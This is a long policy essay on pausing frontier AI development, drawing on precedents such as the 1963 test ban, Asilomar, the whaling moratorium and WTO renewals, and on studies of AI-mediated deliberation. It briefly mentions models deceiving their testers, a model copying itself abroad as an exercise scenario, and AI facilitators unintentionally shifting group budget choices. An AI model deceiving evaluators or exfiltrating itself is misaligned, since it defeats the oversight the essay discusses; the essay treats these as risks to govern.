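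After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the three governments tried again. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal because the governments still couldn't agree on the inspections that banning them would have required. Unlike the moratorium, the treaty was legally binding, had no end date, was open to every country and required three months' notice before withdrawal. More than 100 countries soon signed, though France and China refused.

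The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place after it, underground. AI negotiators could make a similar compromise by banning only the largest training runs, which need so many chips that they are hard to hide, and still allowing research on algorithms. This ban would not stay useful for as long as the test ban did, because better algorithms would let developers achieve more and more with runs below the limit.

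To win the Senate's approval, President Kennedy promised to improve America's ability to detect violations and to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly. If those preparations had been in place in 1961, the Soviet Union's head start would have been much shorter.

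## Using the time that has been bought

Even if rival governments keep their promise to pause, they need something useful to do with the time. Amodei thinks people who wanted a pause in 2023 had no good answer to what they would do with it, because models were too weak to be worth studying. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He adds briefly that the public also needs time to deliberate.

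### Time for research and time for decisions

Safety research and public decisions take different amounts of time. Researchers need chips and working models, and a deadline can't make an experiment succeed. Delegates at a convention need instructions from their governments, and they often reach agreement only because a deadline is close.

If safety research halved the risk every 2.9 months, as it does at full effort in Gan's scenario, a one-month pause would cut the risk by about 21% and a one-year pause by about 94%. But if each halving took two years, a one-year pause would cut the risk by only 29%.

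Lifland is closer to the pessimistic view. He doesn't think researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he wants many years of slowdown. The pause could provide some evidence about who is right. If researchers spent six months trying to stop models from deceiving their testers and the models still did it nearly as often, governments would have a reason to plan a longer pause.

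Research and negotiation can go on at the same time, since negotiation needs little computing power. But they would compete for scientists, because those who understand the models best would also be the most useful advisers to the negotiators.

Some supporters of a halt think the planning can wait. *what happens after we stop ai*, a post on the blog The Real AI, compares the situation to a house fire, which people put out before deciding whether to keep living in the house. Its priority after a halt is social reform, such as a right to appeal to a human when a machine makes an important decision about someone. Postponing the planning is reasonable for the indefinite halt the post discusses, but a one-month pause could end before the parties had agreed on an agenda.

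### How long conventions take

The pause in MacAskill's plan would last a month. Three famous conventions took longer, and how long each one took depended partly on how much its members had prepared.

| Meeting | Length | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | Just under 4 months | One state's plan, written shortly before the start |
| San Francisco, 1945 | 2 months | A draft by the great powers and a deal on voting |
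| Law of the Sea, 1973–1982 | 9 years | Five years of committee work, but no agreed draft |

Fifty-five delegates from twelve of the thirteen states wrote the United States Constitution in Philadelphia between May 25 and September 17, 1787. James Madison had spent months studying why earlier confederations had failed. Virginia's delegates arrived early, turned his ideas into a plan while they waited for the others, and presented it four days after the convention began. The delegates therefore had a plan to debate from the first week, but they still took until mid-July to settle how large and small states would share power in Congress.

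The delegates' instructions also caused trouble. Congress had authorised them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which they decided to replace. Delaware had forbidden its delegates to give up each state's equal vote. Two of New York's three delegates left in July because they thought the convention was exceeding its powers. After the signing, it took another nine months for enough states to ratify the Constitution.

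The San Francisco conference produced the United Nations Charter in half the time, with delegates from 50 countries. But American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials had already drafted most of the charter's structure, largely from American proposals, during seven weeks of talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin then settled the main dispute about Security Council voting at a meeting in Yalta in February 1945. Counting from the start of the Dumbarton Oaks talks, the charter took ten months.

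The smaller countries at the San Francisco conference failed to remove the great powers' veto from the UN charter, but they won changes on economic and social matters and on colonial territories. These changes qualify the remark in Forethought's sketch that the United States wrote almost all of the charter. The American delegation included leading senators from both parties, and the Senate approved the charter by 89 votes to 2 a month after the conference ended.

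The Law of the Sea conference was also partly an attempt to use time that countries had tried to gain. In 1969 the UN General Assembly had made a nonbinding request that they not mine the deep seabed until they agreed on rules. When the conference opened in 1973, more than 150 countries had to cover fishing, navigation, pollution and mining without an agreed draft. They avoided voting as long as consensus seemed possible and treated the treaty as a single package, so a country could accept less on one subject in return for more on another. In 1981 the new Reagan administration reopened the American position because it disliked the mining rules. The United States voted against the finished treaty in 1982, and the treaty came into force only in 1994.

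MacAskill also wants the subjects negotiated together, because he expects many of them to reach politicians at about the same time and thinks that separate treaties might interact badly. His agenda has ten items, so a month would allow three days for each. If 50 delegations gave a ten-minute opening statement on every item, the statements alone would take about 83 hours, or more than ten working days. Ten delegations would need about 17 hours.

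A month could be long enough for a few governments to finish a treaty they had nearly agreed on, but it would almost certainly be too short for 50 governments to start negotiating one.

### What could be ready before the threshold

MacAskill's observation that constitution-writers often do most of their work in advance fits San Francisco better than Philadelphia. Governments that wanted an AI convention to go the same way could prepare several things while AI was still below the threshold:

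- Drafts of each treaty, with the disputed wording marked. Delegates could then begin with a list of disagreements instead of a blank page.
- Delegates and technical advisers who have rehearsed together. As in 1945, they should include some of the politicians whose votes the treaty will need later.
- Mandates that tell each delegation what it may concede without calling home, and whether it may go beyond the official agenda.
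- Voting rules, including who has a veto and what majority can adopt a text if the delegates don't all agree.

Work on voting rules should start first, because a government that knows which votes it would lose will argue about the rules instead of the treaty. Each delegation's negotiating mandate would have to stay secret, because a rival that knew the most the delegation could concede would demand all of it.

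Drafts go out of date, so officials could update them every six months. They could also hold a short exercise each year in which they respond to a surprise, such as evidence that a model has copied itself abroad. The exercise would show which ministries have to approve a concession and how long they take.

### Can AI speed up deliberation?

MacAskill hopes that AI will do some of what long preparation did in 1945. Faster public decisions would be useful. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing US rules for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years of consultation. The paper examines the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind tested in 2024.

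The mediator begins with a short written opinion from each member of a small group. It drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them and holds a simulated election to choose one. The members criticise the winning statement, and the mediator revises it. Each question took about 15 minutes. The mediator wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and participants preferred its statements. The groups were also less divided afterwards. In its revised statements, however, the mediator tended to give minority views more than their share of weight.

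Faster drafting saves only drafting time. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Suppose delegates spend one month of a three-month negotiation reading, drafting and translating, and the other two bargaining and consulting their governments. If AI made the first part 20 times as fast, the negotiation would still take a little over two months.

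AI could also help people deliberate better in the same amount of time. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and Rothschild, 2025), 281 groups each chose a city for an imaginary sporting event, and each member knew things that the others didn't. An AI facilitator got the groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out their least active members. Conventions face a similar difficulty, because one delegation's engineers may know something that everyone needs.

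People may also argue better if they have prepared with AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans, some of whom spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views and how an opponent might reason. Participants then discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for the quality of their discussion than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video, which would put a typical chatbot group ahead of about 62% of the video groups. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. An AI model did the scoring, although the researchers checked a sample of messages by hand.

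Better discussion doesn't always increase agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, talking in groups of three for five minutes at a time. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without help. Yet participants preferred having a facilitator and felt more included, even though the quieter members spoke no more than before.

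The facilitators also moved one charity's average share of the money by as much as 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had instructed them to favour any charity. This apparently happened because they kept repeating unusual suggestions in their summaries, which made the suggestions seem more official. If a summary shifted a treaty's limit on computing power by the same amount, the delegates might not notice either.

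The largest body of experience comes from Stanford University's online platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Software manages the speaking queue and privately prompts quiet members to speak. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. That suggests governments could consult large numbers of citizens during a pause without first training thousands of moderators. However, participants only exchange views and don't have to agree on anything. Gelauff and colleagues also haven't managed to reproduce online the understanding that people develop over coffee and shared meals, and that understanding matters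 a great deal in diplomacy.

Private conversations with a chatbot are a weaker substitute for group deliberation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Their opinions on 65 policy proposals tended to move in the same direction as those of earlier participants who had met, heard from experts and debated. But the meetings had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, and the chatbots did not narrow it. People may need to hear opposing arguments from an actual opponent before they move closer together.

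### Why bargaining between powers is different

The participants in these experiments could change their minds whenever they liked, but a diplomat who finds a rival's argument convincing still has to persuade her government. She may also have instructions to hide what it would accept.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a negotiation. Pairs of people haggled over the sale of a web domain. After they agreed on a deal, an AI go-between interviewed each person in confidence and suggested a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. In 65 of the 75 pairs, both accepted. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among people who had no go-between, though some of that difference may come from the extra attention participants received.

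People could be candid because they had already agreed on a price. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while haggling, because the seller could use it to raise the price. Once the price is settled, the buyer can reveal the deadline safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. The go-between therefore left the price alone in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as when to pay and how to transfer the domain.

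The United States and China could use an AI go-between in the same way after agreeing on a ceiling for AI training. It might find, for example, that one side cared most about which sites inspectors visited and the other about how much notice they gave. The ceiling itself is the equivalent of the price, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that AI could settle it. Delegates might also be less candid than the web domain's buyer because they would expect to bargain with the same rival again.

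There is very little evidence about AI in real diplomacy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. They explain that such work is hard to test because states hide or misrepresent some of their preferences and pursue several goals at once, and because nobody can observe what would have happened if states had chosen differently. Even *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) relies on position papers by people role-playing as countries in a climate exercise.

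The United States and China would also have to agree on which AI model to use. Each would suspect the other's model of favouring its own country's terms. If the convention had met because the newest models might deceive people, delegates who used those models would be taking advice from systems whose future they were deciding. They could reduce both problems by using older models that both sides had tested, and by giving them work that people can check, such as translating drafts or finding contradictions between two treaties. Each delegation could still consult its own model in private.

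### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have twice stopped research to decide how to control it, and both cases show what people do with the time. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

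About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists but also a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the NIH issued detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

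The organisers got results quickly partly because they limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a programme that would use genetic engineering to make weapons. The public had little say until 1976, when Harvard's plans for a new laboratory alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council imposed its own moratorium, and a panel of residents heard evidence for months before recommending that the research go ahead with extra precautions.

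The pause probably sped up the guidelines. Researchers who wanted to get back to work had a good reason to accept some rules, and the NIH could enforce them by withholding grants. But concern was already leading towards regulation, since scientists at a conference in 1973 had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Biologists learned little during the pause about how dangerous the experiments were. Much of the reassuring evidence came from research after the pause, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. This supports Amodei's view that people learn about a technology's risks mainly by studying it.

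AI companies would find it harder to copy Asilomar. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly any business depended on them. The people who agreed to stop also gave up much less than an AI company would.

### The gain-of-function pauses

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. Some virologists use it to learn which mutations would let an animal virus spread between people. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at American government laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

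A federal advisory board, made up mostly of scientists and security specialists, led the review. It held public meetings, considered a paper on the ethics and used a consulting firm's risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The government took another 19 months to turn them into a policy, and lifted the pause in December 2017. Under the policy, a panel of officials would review experiments expected to create or strengthen a potential pandemic virus before the health department paid for them.

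The policy didn't cover research funded by private donors or other governments, and its supporters and critics still disagreed about which experiments counted. The NIH had decided during the pause that it didn't apply to work on bat coronaviruses in the Chinese city of Wuhan. That decision became bitterly controversial after Covid-19 appeared there.

This pause is harder to credit with the result. The health department had been reviewing certain bird flu experiments in advance since 2013, and the new policy mostly extended that approach to other viruses. The government could have ordered the risk assessment without stopping any work. The halt pressured researchers to take part in the review, but they couldn't make the government act on it. At Asilomar, by contrast, the people who wanted to resume were largely the same people who wrote the recommendations.

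On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. He also ended American funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. This time officials had a deadline of 120 days to write the policy. The NIH moved to suspend dozens of projects, but the deadline passed that September without a new policy.

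## Ending the pause without freezing things as they are

Trump's suspension of gain-of-function research outlasted its deadline because it was set to last until a new policy was in place, not until a certain date. An AI pause on similar terms could last for years without anyone deciding that it should. A pause with a fixed end date would end even if governments had made none of the decisions they wanted the time for. Either way, the rule for ending the pause could settle questions that the parties meant to leave open.

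### Who gains from a pause

Stopping every developer on the same day preserves their relative positions. The company with the best model keeps its lead in the market, even over a rival that was about to overtake it, and newcomers that need a large training run can't enter. Countries face the same problem, which is one reason China objects to any deal that keeps it second.

The leading company may also come to prefer the pause. Suppose it earns $5 billion a month and spends $4 billion on developing its next models and $2 billion on everything else, losing $1 billion. If a pause cuts development spending to $1 billion, the company makes a profit of $2 billion a month, and no rival can take its customers by releasing something better. After a year it would have $24 billion to spend on chips for the restart. A company that was confident of building superintelligence first would still want to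 resume, but one that feared losing the race might be content to stay paused.

Other people would have their own reasons to prolong the pause. Inspectors would owe their jobs to it, and workers whom AI might replace would keep theirs for longer. These people could sincerely care about safety and still be slow to accept evidence that it was safe to resume, just as companies losing money would be quick to accept it.

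The organisation that enforces a pause could continue after the pause is no longer needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty for a body that would track the world's AI chips and could stop training runs. MIRI's researchers think the halt might have to last for decades. They accept that the halt creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than they see in the present race. A government could use a register of every large chip cluster to find out which companies, universities or political opponents could run powerful AI without its permission. But if the parties closed the body on the day the pause ended, nobody could check that developers were restarting in agreed steps.

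Under the same draft, only a small number of countries, beginning with the United States and China, must approve a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That is sensible if new evidence makes a fast response necessary, but most of the countries bound by the halt would have little say in when to lift it.

Racing also entrenches the leader, and may do so faster. If the leader's AI systems start the year doing twice as much research as its rival's, and their output grows tenfold while that of the rival's weaker systems grows only fivefold, the leader will end the year doing four times as much research. A pause would have kept the ratio at two. The winner of a race might also be able to make its position permanent by force, whereas the parties to a pause can renegotiate as long as each is strong enough to walk away. The objection that a pause freezes the ranking is therefore most convincing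 when a rival was about to overtake the leader. A common ceiling answers much of this objection because it lets those behind catch up before they stop.

### What happens if nobody agrees

When a pause is due to end, the parties have to decide how tightly to limit AI from then on. On a scale from 0 (a permanent halt) to 10 (no limits), three parties might most prefer 2, 5 and 9. In this example, each party prefers results closer to its own favourite, and all three must consent to any change from the default.

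If the default is 1, the party at 2 will accept only results from 1 to 3, because anything else is further from what it wants than the default. The other two would accept anything in that range, because it is at least as good for them as 1. If the default is 10, only results from 8 to 10 can pass, because the party at 9 will reject anything else. The parties want the same things in both cases, but the first default leads to a near-total halt and the second leaves AI almost unrestricted.

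Nobody could change a default of 5, though it looks fairer, because the party at 2 would veto any increase and the party at 9 would veto any decrease. The same is true of every default from 2 to 9, so governments that chose a moderate default as a stopgap might find that it was permanent.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyses the power of defaults. In its agenda-setter model, one party makes a proposal, and voters must accept it or get the default. The worse the default is for the voters, the more the proposer can get. For example, a school board might want the largest budget possible, while the typical voter wants to spend $100 per household. If the budget falls to $60 when the proposal fails, that voter will accept up to $140, which is as far from $100 as $60 is. If it falls only to $90, the voter will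 accept no more than $110.

Applied to the three parties, the model gives these results, if a party that doesn't mind either way says yes:

| Default | Favourite of the party that proposes | Result if all three must agree | Result if two votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When all three must agree, changing the proposer moves the result by at most one point, while changing the default moves it by five or six. When two votes are enough, the proposer gets exactly what it wants and the default makes no difference. Powerful countries rarely let a majority bind them on security, so an AI agreement would probably work more like the unanimous case. MacAskill's sketch has no rule for deadlock. In practice, that makes the default 10, because a country that promised to pause for a month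 is free to resume afterwards.

A default that everyone dislikes equally would leave more room for compromise. Suppose that if the talks failed, a coin toss would decide between 0 and 10. The party at 2 would end up either two or eight points from its favourite, which averages to five, as it does for each of the others. Each would therefore accept any guaranteed result within five points of its favourite, so anything from 4 to 7 could pass. No government would let a coin toss decide its AI policy, but an independent arbitrator whose ruling nobody could predict might have a similar effect.

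All these results assume the parties obey the default. A country strong enough to ignore a default of 1 would bargain as if the default were 10.

### Four ways to end a pause

| Ending rule | If the parties can't agree | Who can gain by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The pause ends | Those who want to resume |
| Renewal by vote | The pause ends at the next renewal date | Those who want to resume, or who want a favour in return for their vote |
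| Safety criteria | The pause continues | Those who want it to continue |
| Staged renegotiation | The parties keep whatever the first stage made permanent | Whoever expects to be stronger at the next stage |

A fixed date is the simplest of these, and a one-month term leaves little time for anyone to become attached to the pause. But Moorhouse warns in his Forethought paper that when both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the strongest position in the next negotiation, and the original deal might then unravel. In his example of the United States and China, a country that improved its chance of winning from 50% to 90% would raise the minimum it would accept from 100 units to 3,980. It might therefore spend the last weeks of a pause buying chips and preparing training runs instead of looking for a compromise.

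The repeated game between companies has a similar flaw when everybody knows the final month. A company normally keeps its promise because its rivals could retaliate later, but they can't retaliate after the last month. Its rivals can work out that it will cheat then, so they have no reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real people tend to cooperate until fairly near the end, but an uncertain end is still safer than a known one. If there is a 5% chance each month that the pause will end, a company with a discount factor of 0.97 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92. That is just high enough for it to keep its promise when the prize for racing alone is 50, but with a 10% chance it would cheat.

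The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but sets no end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build and control superintelligence safely, and until the public strongly supports building it. Opponents of the ban would have to meet both conditions to end it, so its supporters would never have to win a vote to keep it.

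The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that five Nobel laureates had signed the statement. In a poll released with it, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement lacked details on how to carry out such a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a consensus statement can motivate people to work out the details.

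One missing detail is what counts as a consensus. MIRI's researchers cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% saw a smaller chance, which is close to a consensus if that means two-thirds of researchers, but far from one if it means nine-tenths. The level of risk also matters, because few members of the public would call a 9% chance of extinction safe.

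A strict standard protects people from dangerous systems, but it can also make a pause almost impossible to end. Suppose that nine experts judge whether a new system is safe, and that each has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others:

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a safe system | Chance of approving a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% |
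| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.00005% |

Seven of nine looks like a reasonable choice for a system that could kill everyone, because developers who were wrongly refused could come back with better evidence. But real experts read the same papers and share blind spots, so the chance that they would all miss a danger is much higher than the table implies.

Renegotiating in stages avoids a choice between an early end and an indefinite ban. Moorhouse suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit the countries to negotiate about the rest near the end of that time. This limits the damage if either country's values change, or if its leaders acted on AI advice they didn't fully understand. He cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable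 the continent's resources would be. He thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

The Antarctic Treaty also addressed the risk that countries would use the pause to improve their positions. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of their claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognised nor cancelled the claims, but under it, nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a claim. The treaty had no expiry date, so it continued by default. Parties could ask for a conference to review it after 30 years, but when that point came in 1991, none did. They instead signed a protocol that banned mining, and any of them can ask for a review of the protocol from 2048.

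An AI agreement could borrow the rule about claims. If later limits on computing power depended on how many chips each country owned when the pause ended, countries would buy as many as possible during the pause. Counting the chips on the day the pause began would remove that incentive but make the old ranking permanent. A formula that ignored ownership, such as an equal ceiling for each major power, would avoid both problems in principle, although a country with more chips would still have an advantage if the agreement collapsed.

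### Forty years of the whaling moratorium

Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its members promised to assess the effects of this decision on whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits.

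According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, the Commission paused commercial whaling partly because scientific uncertainty had made it hard to agree on catch limits and because members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable. The wording of the decision implied that better science might allow some hunting to resume. But better science could resolve only the uncertainty about whale numbers, and many members would have opposed whaling however many whales there were.

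The Commission's scientists followed the decision and designed a cautious procedure for calculating catch limits, which the members accepted in 1994. But the members also wanted rules for inspection and other safeguards before anyone resumed whaling. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), they recalled their commitment to the assessment and turned to this wider scheme, which they argued about for more than a decade and never finished.

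The voting rule helped keep the ban in place. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and the moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to seven, one more than it needed. A supermajority rule protects whatever the default is, and the vote had made the ban the default. Nine of those 32 voters could have blocked the moratorium, but once it passed, the same number could block its repeal.

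Countries that wanted to hunt found ways around the whaling moratorium. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006. In 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted by 40 to 27 to declare that its purpose was to conserve whales, although governments had founded it in 1946 partly to ensure the orderly development of the whaling industry. Japan announced that December that it would leave, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the following July.

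The whaling moratorium is still in force 40 years after it began, so it has worked badly as a pause, although it has worked very well as a conservation measure. Conservationists consider it critical to the survival of many species. An AI pause with a scientific review could also persist if some of the parties object to superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its effect on work or religion. The drafters should decide at the start whether those reasons can keep the pause in force. If they leave this vague, countries that agreed to a temporary measure will feel cheated, and some may leave, as Japan did.

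### The e-commerce moratorium

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made a temporary promise with the opposite default, which would lapse unless they renewed it by consensus. They agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads and streamed films. They renewed the promise repeatedly, often for about two years at a time, until their ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026.

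Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that the United States wanted a long extension of the moratorium, at first a permanent one, while Brazil resisted renewing it for more than about two years. According to the US government, in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members backed an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The moratorium expired at the end of the month, for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

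The default explains part of this failure. If Brazil most wanted a two-year extension and the default was no extension, it should have accepted anything up to four years, but the proposed extension would have lasted four years and nine months. The United States should also have preferred two years to nothing, yet it wouldn't settle for two years. It may have thought that a short renewal would only lead to the same argument in 2028. Negotiators who expect to meet again sometimes accept a bad result today to improve their position next time, and the simple model leaves that out.

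Within days, 23 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, had promised not to impose e-commerce duties on one another, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). In May, Turkey said it would no longer oppose a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed one, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that another two-day meeting ended without a decision on the "currently lapsed" moratorium. By November 30, substantive talks had not resumed in any negotiating area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

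A lapse does limited harm in trade, because a government still has to design and collect any duty it becomes free to charge. But AI developers could start training the day a pause lapsed. A smaller group that kept pausing without the holdouts would also be worse off than the 23 trading countries, since the holdouts could use the time to overtake it.

Frequent renewals make a lapse much more likely. If three parties must all agree to each renewal, and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, a pause has an 86% chance of surviving one renewal but a 16% chance of surviving 12 monthly renewals.

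### The seabed deadline

The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It licenses companies to explore for metals but has never finished its rules for commercial mining. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) lets a country whose company intends to apply for a mining licence give the Authority two years to complete the rules. If the Authority misses the deadline and an application is pending, its Council must still consider and provisionally approve the application. Governments disagree about whether the Council could still reject it.

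In 2021, the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, triggered the two-year deadline for finishing the rules. The deadline passed on July 9, 2023, and the rules weren't ready. Twelve days later, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that nobody should mine commercially without rules, but it put off deciding what to do if a company applied. In a second decision that day, the International Seabed Authority (2023) recorded that no application had arrived and set the aim of adopting the rules at its 2025 session.

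The Authority missed that target as well. In Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), a conservationist who follows the talks said in July 2026 that the Authority would not adopt the rules that year either. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Many companies with exploration contracts were spending far less than they had planned, and they blamed the lack of mining rules.

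The Metals Company applied to the American government for permission instead. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. In November 2026 the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority's secretary-general maintains that any mining under such a permit would violate international law. One veteran delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining without internationally agreed rules "can no longer be ruled out".

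Nauru's deadline failed partly because the members had never agreed on what the default meant. The Council could avoid the question as long as nobody applied, so missing the deadline changed very little. But a pause with no visible end gave a company with investors to repay a reason to leave the system. An AI developer might do the same if it saw no route to approval and could move its staff and chips to a country outside the agreement.

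### Terms that make a pause easier to end

Drafters could avoid the whaling problem by making each extension harder to obtain. A simple majority might extend a pause once, two-thirds a second time and three-quarters after that. Supporters would then have to persuade more people to keep the pause going, whereas the whaling rule required opponents to persuade more people to end it. The voting rule would matter less in an agreement between two rivals, where either can end the pause by refusing to extend it.

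The default could fall between a continued pause and unrestricted development. If talks failed, developers could resume at a limited pace for six months, after which the parties would meet again. This default would be hard to change during those six months, but it would expire before it became permanent. It would also make a last-minute race less rewarding, because nobody could use all their new chips at once.

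A levy could remove the leader's financial interest in delay. The company in the earlier example went from losing $1 billion a month to making $2 billion, so a charge of $3 billion a month would leave it no better off than before the pause. Governments could spend the money on safety research. To set the levy, they would have to estimate how much each company was saving, and every company would have a reason to understate the amount.

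The body that enforces the pause also needs a planned end. It could supervise the restart for a fixed period, such as two years, and then destroy its confidential records and close unless the parties voted to create a successor. Governments would have to state the successor's purpose in a new mandate. The International Whaling Commission changed its purpose without a new mandate, and its members still disagree about whether the change was legitimate.

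### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a much longer delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then spend as long as it needs working out what kind of future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection. Ordinary life would continue, but until people had thought much harder about ethics, they would put off changes that could irreversibly commit all later generations. MacAskill discusses the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

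A long delay is attractive mainly because it would sacrifice almost nothing compared with how large the future could be. The expansion of the universe carries only a few of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range each year. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore forfeit a few millionths of them, which is a small loss if the reflection makes people even slightly more likely to use the rest well. The calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for new medicines, so it supports delaying space settlement much better than delaying AI.

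The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He pointed out that irreversible change is normal. Within a few decades, millions of small choices about work, families and technology add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argued, would require a powerful central authority whose control would be stifling.

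The authority would also have to decide when people had reflected enough, and that decision would end its own power. Even a well-meaning authority might not last. If each year there were a 1% chance that it would collapse or a small group would capture it, its chance of surviving would be 37% over a century and 0.004% over a thousand years.

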